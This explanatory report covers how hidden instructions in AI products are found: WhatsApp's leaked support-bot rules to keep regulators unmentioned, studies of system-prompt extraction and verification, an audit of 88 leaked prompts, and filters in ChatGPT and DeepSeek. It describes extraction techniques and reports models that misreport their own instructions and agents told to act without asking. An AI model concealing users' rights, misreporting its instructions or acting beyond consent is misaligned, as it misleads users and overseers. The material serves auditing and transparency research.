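OpenAI's models ignore instructions in documents by default, partly because attackers can hide commands in a web page for an AI to read and obey, which is known as prompt injection. An operator that wants the model to follow its own notes has to mark them as trusted or move them into the system prompt. Outsiders don't know whether WhatsApp did either, so they can't tell from the text alone how the assistant behaved.

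The blocks could have reached other companies' AI systems. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Redact's finding that WhatsApp's server also delivered them to Google's and Bing's crawlers, which collect pages for search engines. The order about regulators did not name the assistant it was meant for, but nobody has shown that another company's model followed it.

Redact also checked 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which run on the same system, and found no hidden blocks. Meta may have written none for those services, or a publishing fault may have exposed the blocks only on WhatsApp's site. Finding no blocks on a page is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has no such rules.

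### How outsiders could check the find

Redact saved a copy of every page it read. Those copies would not have convinced a sceptic, because a company with something to sell could have edited them. A screenshot would not have helped either, because the text never appeared on screen.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages, provided better evidence. It fetches each page from the website's server and stores the code, including parts that a browser doesn't display. The instructions appear in its copy of the account-deletion page from 05:48 UTC on 9 October but not in its copy from 02:37 UTC on 18 October. Anyone can open both copies and search the source. Both match Redact's record, in which the blocks were still present at 21:40 UTC on 15 October and had gone from all 80 pages by 02:08 UTC on 18 October.

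According to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), WIRED's journalists examined archived copies from 9 October themselves and confirmed that they contained the instructions. This Ukrainian report relies on another outlet's summary of WIRED's article. Cornelißen adds that the blocks disappeared after WIRED contacted WhatsApp.

An archived page proves what a server sent at one moment, but not that any AI system used the text. WhatsApp confirmed that its support chatbot did, telling WIRED that the blocks were instructions for it. Together, the archive and the admission make the wording about as certain as outside evidence can. The text came from the help pages rather than a chatbot's replies, so there is no risk that a model made it up. The total of 102 blocks is less certain than the wording of the deletion note, because the before-and-after copies that Saltman cites cover only the page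 with that note, and the rest of the count depends on Redact's files.

### A publishing bug and a wish to avoid legal advice

WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, told WIRED that the text had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which the company had fixed. This is plausible, because a block labelled for inclusion in a language model's input does not belong in a page sent to a browser, and a company that wanted to keep the instructions secret would be unlikely to publish them deliberately.

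The bug explains only why outsiders could read the instructions, and WhatsApp could have fixed it without changing what the assistant receives. In the statement as Saltman relays it, WhatsApp does not say that it withdrew the rules about regulators and privacy law. Those rules may still be in effect, but outsiders can no longer look them up.

Breckman's other explanation was that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". This is a reasonable defence of the block about lawsuits. A support assistant that guesses at WhatsApp's liability could badly mislead a user and could also bind the company. Cornelißen cites a recent ruling against Google by a regional court in Aachen, Germany, in which the court treated a bot's answer as the operator's own statement. Most of the orders in that block are what a cautious lawyer would write, and a user who follows the advice to consult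 a professional will probably hear about the regulator anyway.

The defence is much weaker for the deletion page. That block applied to people who had lost a phone, whether or not they had mentioned the law, and it did not send them to a lawyer. Cornelißen argues that telling someone a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp's own policy supports him, since it gives every European user the same information. If the company only wanted to keep its assistant out of legal argument, it could have supplied a fixed, lawyer-approved answer with a link to the policy. Cornelißen recommends much the same to anyone who builds a support bot.

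The two remaining instructions on the deletion page are easier to justify. A different phone with a new number probably wouldn't open the old account. Manual deletion carries a risk of fraud, because a stranger could claim to own someone else's account and have it removed. But that risk doesn't fully justify the instruction, since WhatsApp says in its policy that it sometimes asks for identity documents to verify who owns an account.

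### Effects on users, and the regulators

Redact read the instructions but did not test the assistant, so nobody outside the company knows how often it followed them. Until mid-October, anyone could have tested this by asking the assistant what to do about an account on a lost phone, asking again in different words, and recording whether it ever mentioned a regulator. A test run now would measure the current assistant, which may have different instructions.

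It is also unclear how long the rules were in force. Redact first saw them on 8 October. Older copies of the public help pages in the Internet Archive might show that the bug began exposing them earlier, but WhatsApp could have been giving its assistant the same instructions for months before that.

The published accounts do not identify any user who lost a remedy. The rights to erasure and to complain, in Articles 17 and 77 of the GDPR, apply whether or not a chatbot mentions them. The more likely harm is that someone who would have complained never learned that they could. The number of people exposed to the deletion rule is hard to estimate, because those people had lost the phone they would normally have used to message WhatsApp's support.

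A European regulator could start from Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires a company that declines to act on a request, such as one for erasure, to tell the person within a month that they may complain to a supervisory authority. If a locked-out user's message to the assistant counted as such a request, an answer that didn't mention the right to complain would not have met this requirement. WhatsApp could still have met it by sending the information separately.

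No regulator appears to have responded publicly to the case by early December 2026. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, covers the use of private messages and sensitive data to train AI models. It reports commitments from several unnamed technology companies but does not mention support assistants or hidden instructions.

WhatsApp holds the best records of what the assistant told people, but it generally deletes customer-support communications 30 days after dealing with them or 90 days after receiving them, whichever is sooner. If this covers chats with the assistant, most conversations that ended before the blocks disappeared would have been deleted by 17 November. WhatsApp makes exceptions for legal claims and regulatory investigations, and it generally keeps correspondence about GDPR requests for a year, so people who made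 a formal request are the most likely to have a record still on its servers.

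## Extracting system prompts, and an audit of 88 products

Investigators rarely find a product's instructions in its web pages, as Redact did with WhatsApp. They usually have to recover a system prompt by questioning the product, a method called prompt extraction. A chatbot's answers about its own instructions are unreliable. The chatbot may refuse to reveal them, paraphrase them, give a false answer to keep them confidential, or make up a plausible prompt.

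Suppose the loan assistant is asked for its instructions and produces a page of text containing the line "When offers are close, prefer Lender A." Before accusing the operator of false advertising, an investigator has to establish that the line comes from the prompt and that the model hasn't changed its meaning.

### Agreement between repeated attempts

The usual check is to extract the prompt many times and see whether the results agree, since a model that invents a prompt should invent a different one each time. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) was the first systematic test of this idea. The researchers gave 11 models prompts whose text the researchers already knew, then asked for that text in up to 105 different ways, each in a fresh conversation.

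To turn agreement into a number, they trained a smaller model on 16,000 extractions. For each extraction, it estimated what share of the secret prompt the text contained, judging by the other extractions of the same prompt. The researchers kept the one with the highest estimate as their guess. They counted a guess g as approximately right if it contained at least 90% of the true prompt p in the right order:

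LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here |p| is the length of the true prompt in tokens, and LCS(p, g) is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other tokens come between them. By this standard, they recovered between 68% and 95% of the prompts, depending on the model. For most models, guesses with an estimate above 90% were right more than nine times in ten.

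Agreement was therefore a good sign of a true recovery, at least for short prompts and models that are now several years old. The researchers also tried to extract prompts from commercial products, including Claude 3 Sonnet, for which a version of the prompt was already public. Extractions in several languages all produced the same text, which lacked three sentences from the public version and had one new sentence. They thought Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the nine days between the two versions.

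That is plausible, but the three missing sentences covered stereotyping, controversial topics, and help with expressing contested views. An investigator checking a claim of political neutrality would most want to see these three. Repeating the extraction couldn't settle whether Anthropic had deleted them or Claude was leaving them out every time.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that an automated agent extracted the prompts of all 41 models it tried. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They acknowledge that this measures agreement, not accuracy. Only 2% of the recoveries contained actual prompt text. Another 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic promises to be helpful, honest and harmless,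 which a model could produce from its training even without a prompt. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever technique the agent used.

Outside evidence is more convincing than agreement. Zheng and colleagues compared part of their extraction from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with text that others had recovered from the program's files, and found a similarity of 0.94. Because the recovered text didn't come from a model's answers, the match is strong evidence that the extraction was largely right. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, but this is weaker evidence because Grok could have learned the published text from the web.

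### One changed word

A reconstructed prompt with a similarity of 0.89 can still get a hidden rule wrong, because the rule can depend on a single word. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One false reconstruction told the assistant to refuse to do all three. It scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and 97 on BERTScore, which is meant to compare meaning. A correct reconstruction, worded differently and laid out as code, scored 27 and 87.

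The 90% test above has the same weakness. If the loan assistant's prompt is "When offers are close, prefer Lender A" and the extracted version is "When offers are close, never prefer Lender A", the extraction scores 100% because it contains every word of the true prompt in the right order. Overall scores are useful for comparing extraction methods, but an investigator who wants to quote one sentence needs evidence that the sentence is accurate.

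Li and colleagues tested an older method of extracting system prompts on 150 prompts, ranging from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. The method did worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and worse again when the researchers hid everything except the final answer, as many products do. A new method that rebuilds the prompt section by section improved the accuracy of the recovered text by about 12% on average over earlier methods.

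### A planted secret

Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model invented the text it reveals by planting something it could not guess. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Nevan, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random code of 16 letters and digits into each model's system prompt, with an order never to reveal it. They tested the 363 text models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to models from many companies. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal its code, and only an exact copy counted. There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible codes, so a model had almost no chance of guessing the right one.

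The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models. It failed with 50 and couldn't test the other 17, some of which produced only audio or were no longer available. Despite the paper's title, Serpa and colleagues warn that this is not a rate for language models in general. The catalogue was one company's selection on 6 October 2026, and an obscure role-playing model counts the same as one with millions of users. A model counted as leaking after one successful conversation, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary attempt would work. The agent also moved on from each model after the first success, so the results can't show which techniques are most effective.

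The 50 models that kept the code include many of the newest, among them Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and every version of GPT-6 in the catalogue. Three groups of techniques alone accounted for about 1,700 conversations with the remaining models, none of which revealed the code. Serpa and colleagues point out that another technique might still succeed. Even so, an investigator will probably have more trouble with a product built on a recent model than the headline figure suggests.

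System prompts may be easier to extract from products built by smaller operators. Serpa and colleagues cite Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who examined 14,904 custom GPTs, the chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT, and found 92.2% vulnerable to extraction.

Nevan shows that text in a system prompt can be extracted exactly, even when the prompt forbids it. But a code is much easier to check than a business rule. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and a code is either right or wrong, while a model reporting a rule about Lender A can soften it or leave out its exceptions. The researchers also tested models without the filters an operator might add.

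### Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

Some products refuse to discuss their instructions, but their ordinary answers still contain traces of them. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small model to write the system prompt that probably produced a given set of answers. They took the names and descriptions of about 26,000 real chatbots and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each. They gave each simulated chatbot four harmless requests about what it was and what it could do, and collected 64 short answers. They trained the small model on 25,000 of these examples.

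The method recovers the meaning of a prompt much better than its wording. On new prompts of the same artificial kind, the reconstructions scored 98 out of 100 for similarity of meaning but only 37 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the scores were 90 and 6. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated 76% of the reconstructions as likely to produce answers similar to those from the real prompt.

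This is enough to copy a chatbot's general character, but it would miss many of the rules that matter for a claim of neutrality. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes the chatbot a historian until the user types a particular word, after which it becomes a technology forecaster. Without that word, the method would find only the historian. Similarly, the loan assistant's rule applies only when two offers are close, so if nobody asks about two close offers, none of the answers will contain any trace of Lender A.

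An investigator who already has a suspected prompt, perhaps from a leak, can use a prompt membership test to check whether the product is running on it, which is easier than extracting the prompt. The investigator gives the suspected prompt to a copy of the same model, puts the same questions to the copy and the product many times, and checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. This is a comparison with a reference model, except that the copy carries the suspected rule.

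The investigator also needs to know which model the product uses. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used a similar comparison to find out. They set up 60 services on six models. For each service, they gave all six models the extracted prompt and picked the model whose answers were most like the service's. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

If the model and its settings are the same, a clear difference in the answers would be good evidence that the product runs on a different prompt. A match is weaker evidence that the prompts are the same, because two prompts that differ only in the line about Lender A will give the same answers to almost every question. The test therefore has to include situations in which the disputed rule would apply.

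### Collections of leaked prompts

Volunteers gather extracted prompts in public collections on GitHub, and researchers have started to study them in bulk. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four collections into 407 files from 62 companies. Only 31 of the files were official publications, all from Anthropic. The researchers say they cannot verify whether the others are accurate, complete or correctly dated.

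They could, however, compare leaked and official prompts for five Claude models. In four pairs, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the five-word sequences in the official text. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 38%, possibly because the two files were from different dates or the extraction was poor. The high overlap in the other four pairs suggests that the leaks are authentic but doesn't prove it, because a model could have picked up the official text elsewhere.

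The leaked files were also 6.6 times as long on average, at about 20,200 words compared with 3,100 for the official prompts. By the researchers' rough automatic classification, tools and technical procedures made up 57% of the leaked text but 17% of the official text, while safety policy made up 9% of the leaked text and 34% of the official text. The official prompts therefore give a misleading impression of what Claude's instructions are mostly about. The extra 17,000 words are mainly operating instructions and so probably harmless, but nobody could confirm this from the official version.

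### How the AISPA audit worked

AISPA, a proposal by Lin and colleagues for auditing system prompts, includes the most detailed attempt so far to judge such prompts from the user's perspective. The researchers took the prompts of 88 products from six GitHub collections and looked for instructions that protect users or work against them. They analyzed the prompts in spans, each usually one sentence with a single instruction. They ignored "core logic", the instructions a product needs to do its job.

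Each remaining span could receive a label of +1 (protective) or −1 (problematic) on any of eight dimensions:

- transparency about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for the user's choices, including freedom from manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness, inclusion and neutrality

The labelling took three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 first read each prompt once for every dimension and proposed labels, with instructions to include doubtful cases. Six trained annotators then divided the prompts among themselves, rejected proposals that the text did not support, and added spans that Claude had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the resulting labels and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed, because a wrong one could damage a product's reputation.

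In the audit, 34 of the 88 products (39%) had at least one problematic instruction. While 87 products had at least one protective instruction, only 21 had them on all eight dimensions, and 14 of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Some of the problematic instructions are plainly deceptive. One product's prompt told its model never to say it was an AI language model, and another told its model to work the user's personal information into answers without explaining where the information came from.

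Others have little to do with deception. The most common problems, found in 18% of products, concerned respect for the user's choices. They often came from coding assistants and autonomous agents that were told to carry out a plan without asking first. Another instruction told the model to assume that a command had worked if it saw no output, which is risky engineering but doesn't mislead anyone about whose interests the product serves. The figure of 34 products therefore doesn't mean that 34 companies are deceiving their customers.

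### The findings on neutrality

Lin and colleagues define the dimension on fairness, inclusion and neutrality in terms of discrimination, stereotypes and partisan distortion, so it covers less than its name suggests. Their example of a protective instruction is to adapt the model's tone to the user "while staying polite and neutral", which concerns manners more than balance. Their example of a problematic one is for the model to consider itself uncensored and free to say offensive things. Neither example would help anyone decide whether a comparison site favours a lender.

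Problems with fairness and neutrality were not especially common. Lin and colleagues chart the share of products affected but don't discuss it. They do report that truthfulness had the second-highest rate of problematic instructions, at 14.8%. The rate for fairness and neutrality can't have been higher, so at most 13 of the 88 products had a problematic instruction of this kind.

This count omits some of the most relevant instructions. The experts set aside 29 spans from 15 products as a grey area, neither clearly problematic nor harmless. These included instructions to avoid "woke" answers and one describing a model able to argue for or against any political position. Lin and colleagues treat these as deliberate product choices that weaken protection against harm and unfairness. An instruction to avoid "woke" answers might be acceptable in a product that advertises a conservative outlook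 but would be hard to reconcile with a promise of political neutrality. An auditor has to read the advertising to tell these cases apart, and the AISPA method did not include that step.

The exclusion of core logic causes a similar difficulty for commercial rules. A loan assistant whose job is to compare loans can do it without the line about Lender A, so the line is open to audit, presumably under truthfulness or manipulation. But if the operator describes the job as selling Lender A's loans, the line becomes core logic and is excluded from the audit. The operator and the misled borrower would disagree about what the product is for.

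### How far the audit can be trusted

The abstract of the AISPA paper says the audit reviewed 3,249 instructions, but the counts in the results don't add up to that number. The results contain 1,818 labelled spans. Some spans count under more than one dimension, so there are 2,420 labels, of which 2,346 are protective and 74 problematic. With the grey area included, the totals are 1,847 spans and 2,464 labels. The figure of 3,249 may include proposals from Claude that the annotators rejected, but Lin and colleagues do not explain it. The counts in the results are safer to quote because the paper defines them.

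Claude's role in the first round raises a question of bias, since Anthropic came first in the ranking of companies. Its products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. The researchers also gave Claude the company's name with each prompt.

If Claude was too generous to Anthropic and marked a bland sentence as protective, a human annotator could easily reject the label. It was harder to catch a problematic instruction that Claude had overlooked, because an annotator had to notice it unaided in a prompt that could be 100,000 characters long, and the experts saw only what the annotators passed on. The reviewers could also see which company each prompt came from, because their software grouped the prompts by organisation. They agreed well in a trial, with a score of 0.933, but it covered only 20 spans. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of Claude's labels the reviewers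 changed, which would have helped to show how well the review worked.

Some of the results count against strong favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking received 83 protective labels, two more than Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt length is a simpler explanation for much of Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic writes very long prompts and the ranking counts instructions without adjusting for length. Patsakis and colleagues found the same effect when they searched their files for words about harm. Anthropic's files had 26 times as many mentions as xAI's in total, but only 5% more per 10,000 words. Repeating the first round with another company's model and with the names removed would be a fairly easy way to test for bias.

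The prompts themselves are another source of doubt. The collections' maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they check a prompt by extracting it in several separate sessions, so the audit shares that method's weaknesses. Lin and colleagues also looked for each prompt in the other five collections and found a match for 50 of the 88. The texts overlapped by more than 70% in 22 cases and were nearly identical in 8. Low overlap often has an innocent cause, such as versions from different dates or a collector who left out the tool descriptions, and high overlap isn't always independent confirmation, because one collector may have copied from another.

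Leak collections also over-represent products that are popular with programmers and whose prompts are easy to extract. The 88 products include 37 general-purpose chatbots and 25 coding assistants, but Lin and colleagues list no shopping assistant or loan-comparison service, where companies would be most tempted to hide a commercial rule. Successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok count as separate products. The 39% figure therefore describes these 88 prompts and shouldn't be applied to AI products in general.

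Finally, Lin and colleagues judged the text of the prompts and did not test how the products behaved. For example, they found no problematic instructions in Grok 4's prompt, although that version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. The audit would also miss rules in the weights, in filters or in retrieved documents. And it gives a protective label to a prompt that tells a model never to lie, whether or not the model obeys.

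### Secrecy, the public interest and legal risk

Operators object to extraction partly because it could help attackers. Li and colleagues measured how much a recovered prompt raised the success rate of later attacks. By this measure, their extraction method beat earlier ones by 6% on a chatbot and by about 30% on agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. Extraction is therefore probably a greater risk for products that can act on a user's behalf than for those that only answer questions.

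However, instructing a model to keep its system prompt secret offers little protection. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on four leading models, simply telling the model not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the original by only 6%, and describing the likely attacks in detail reduced it by 18%. Serpa and colleagues note that OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or relied on for security. Operators who follow this advice have less to lose from disclosure.

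Operators also want to protect their design work, and Li and colleagues call the system prompt a critical piece of intellectual property. This is a fair objection to publishing whole prompts, but a much weaker one to publishing a single sentence. Most of the design work is in the long instructions about tools and formats, not in the few lines of public interest, which contradict what the company tells its customers. An investigator could publish the line about Lender A, with the evidence for it, and keep the rest private. Lin and colleagues would protect operators further by having independent auditors review prompts confidentially.

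Neumann, Pi and Singh found that users want transparency, which counts against these objections. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Neumann works, reports that 89% of participants wanted it and that 79% also wanted some control over system prompts. When an operator won't disclose its system prompt, extraction is often the only way for outsiders to reveal it, as with Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump.

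People who extract system prompts take some legal risk, though how much is unclear. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret but expressly permits reverse engineering. Asking a public chatbot ordinary questions and studying the answers looks like reverse engineering. Investigators who pretend to be employees of the operator are in a weaker position, even if they lie only to the chatbot. An operator whose terms of service forbid attempts to recover the prompt could also close an investigator's account or sue for breach of contract.

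Lin and colleagues avoided these questions. They state that they used only material that was already public and did not extract, reverse-engineer or solicit any prompts themselves. This is a sensible precaution for a university team, but it leaves the risk with the volunteers who run the collections on which the research depends.

Courts and regulators that can demand documents don't need to extract system prompts. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which a court sent two developers to prison after finding that they had written and modified system prompts to make their AI companion app produce prohibited content.

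## Filters outside the prompt: blocked names in ChatGPT and censorship in DeepSeek

Even a perfectly extracted system prompt leaves out any filters, so outsiders have to infer them from how the product behaves.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users found that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT display "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users soon reported it for Australian mayor Brian Hood, television news anchor David Faber, and Italian data-protection expert Guido Scorza.

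One popular theory was that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had arranged to have his name removed. He denied it, and ZME Science noted that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but crashed as it typed "David Mayer", so the trigger was the exact name rather than the person. 404 Media tested whether both law professors' names were blocked because the New York Times cites their work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other writers cited there produced no error.

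Users also tried disguising the name. One reported on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT understood it in base64, a code that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. But 404 Media found that ChatGPT failed when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Both results would make sense if software was searching ChatGPT's output for the exact name, because ChatGPT has to write the name to reverse the letters but can discuss an encoded name without writing it out.

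The problem also depended on which interface people used. Meigo reported in the forum discussion *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* that four OpenAI models gave no error when used through other companies' interfaces. Willison (2024) likewise wrote that the fault affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API. This made the models' weights an unlikely cause, but it didn't rule out ChatGPT's system prompt, because a program that calls the API doesn't normally send that prompt.

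The abrupt stop was the best evidence that the prompt wasn't the cause. A model told to avoid a name still has to write something, perhaps an apology or a change of subject, and its wording varies. The same error message each time and a closed conversation point to the software around the model.

OpenAI partly confirmed this. According to *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald, the company said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection. A spokesman added that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but he would not discuss individual cases. The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again by Tuesday 3 December, while the other five names still caused the error. ChatGPT's own explanations did not help.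 It told one newspaper that it wasn't sure what had happened and gave another a list of possibilities that included "incomplete datasets".

OpenAI did not publish the list of names or its reasons for including them. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* traces the block on Hood to 2023, about a month after he threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false statements about him. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, and Scorza had written about using the GDPR to have OpenAI delete his data. OpenAI seems to have blocked the names of people who had complained, though this doesn't explain the block on Zittrain, who had asked for nothing and didn't know why he was on the list.

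A filter that prevents false accusations against real people is easy to defend and doesn't by itself contradict a claim of neutrality. The same tool could hide a company's critics, and outsiders who can't see the list have trouble telling the two uses apart. Outsiders found this filter only because it visibly broke the product. A filter that replaced Lender B with Lender A in the loan assistant's answers would cause no visible failure.

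### Comparing the app, the API and the weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, allows a more thorough comparison because it publishes its models' weights and also offers the models through an app and an API. An investigator can put the same question to the app, the API and a copy of the model run from the published weights, and see which of them refuse to answer.

| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's API | Weights run elsewhere | Likely place of the rule |
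|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The app's filter or system prompt |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | A filter or instruction on DeepSeek's servers |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The weights, perhaps with a filter as well |

The comparison works only if all three use the same model version, wording and language, and if whoever hosts the downloaded weights adds no filter of their own. The investigator should repeat each question and include control questions that are equally sensitive but unrelated to the suspected rule.

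For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, researchers have found restrictions in all three places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the app's servers that monitor questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite responses about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of R1 through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025, with 646 politically sensitive prompts and 20 harmless ones for comparison. Sometimes the API returned only the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that it is filtered too.

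Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined the downloadable model for what they call local censorship, meaning refusals peculiar to one company's model rather than shared by most models. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. Without the comparison with o3-mini-high, a researcher could have mistaken ordinary refusals for censorship specific to DeepSeek.

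The researchers therefore built their own collection. They derived 96 categories of sensitive subjects from material that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three control models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 of the rest that R1 censored. R1's refusal rate on this collection is therefore 100% by construction and doesn't measure how often R1 censors ordinary political questions. DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, censored 13.4% of the same prompts, but the comparison is biased in V3's favour because the researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored.

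The collection does establish that the censorship persists when someone runs R1 privately, with no DeepSeek server involved. The censored responses are recognisable because R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, left the reasoning empty. In 97.3% of these responses it went straight to a stock statement favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused outright. A user could easily mistake such a statement for text inserted by a filter.

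Censorship trained into a model can spread to products whose operators never wanted it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's censorship carries over to smaller models trained on its output. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that independent groups have edited R1's weights to produce versions that answer the sensitive questions, with little loss of performance on other tasks.

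### How often DeepSeek refuses

Published refusal rates for DeepSeek vary greatly, mostly because researchers ask different questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusals in only 2.5% of responses to English prompts and 2.7% of responses to Chinese prompts between July and September 2025. The prompts covered a broad range of social issues, and the refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. A low average across many subjects can obscure a strict rule about a few of them.

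*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek refused 90.3% of a set of political requests when they concerned China and 11.1% of the same requests when they concerned a foreign country. Only the country changed between the paired requests, so general caution can't explain the gap. The Chinese models in the study also tended to refuse help with peaceful rallies in support of the government, which suggests that they were sensitive to people organising at all, not just to criticism.

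Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions and, as a control, a set of less sensitive ones. The gap between the two groups of models narrowed on the less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models had merely been weaker or more cautious in general, the gap should have remained. According to the think tank CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the 145 questions, and the Western models refused 0–3%. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that Chinese regulation caused the difference.

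Varying the wording of a question can help distinguish a rule about a subject from caution about harm. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Chinese models that refused to discuss Tiananmen did so however mildly the researchers asked, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording became more provocative. GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, but refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed these refusals.

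These patterns are good evidence of a restriction, but they don't show where it is. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish rules in the model's weights from rules on the company's servers. To tell them apart, somebody has to run the weights on other servers.

### Criticising Trump and criticising Xi

A refusal that persists in the weights must have come from training, but that doesn't mean anyone at the company decided on it. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from July 2026, reported that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of China, Thailand or Saudi Arabia. The story was based on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, gets its funding from a trust that Meta set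 up, and included a Meta model in its tests.

The Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it named four targets, such as the leader and the government. It sent each model seven kinds of request about each target, five times each. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced a usable response. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so no local speech law applied to the user.

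Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 2.8 to 27, as expected with only ten places.

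| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board tested the models themselves rather than the chatbots that most people use. It reached them through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off the optional content filters, and gave every model the same short system prompt. For DeepSeek, this meant running the published weights on servers that DeepSeek doesn't control, so the refusals by R1-0528 and V3.2 probably come from training.

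By this measure DeepSeek's models don't stand out from Google's or Meta's, but they do on opinions about China. When asked whether Chinese leaders and institutions were doing a good job or deserved support or protest, V3.2 took the favourable side in all 60 of its answers and R1-0528 in 84% of 56. Grok 4 Fast did so in 2% of 60. R1-0528 was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so its answers about China don't just reflect a general tendency to favour governments.

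The Board could not determine why the models treated leaders differently, but this could have happened without a rule about any leader. Text about people who mock the Thai king often mentions arrest and prison, while text about people who mock an American president seldom does. If a company also trains its model to avoid helping with things that could get someone hurt, the model may learn to treat a flyer against the king as dangerous. The models' written reasons fit this explanation, though such reasons are unreliable. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 for the permissive places.

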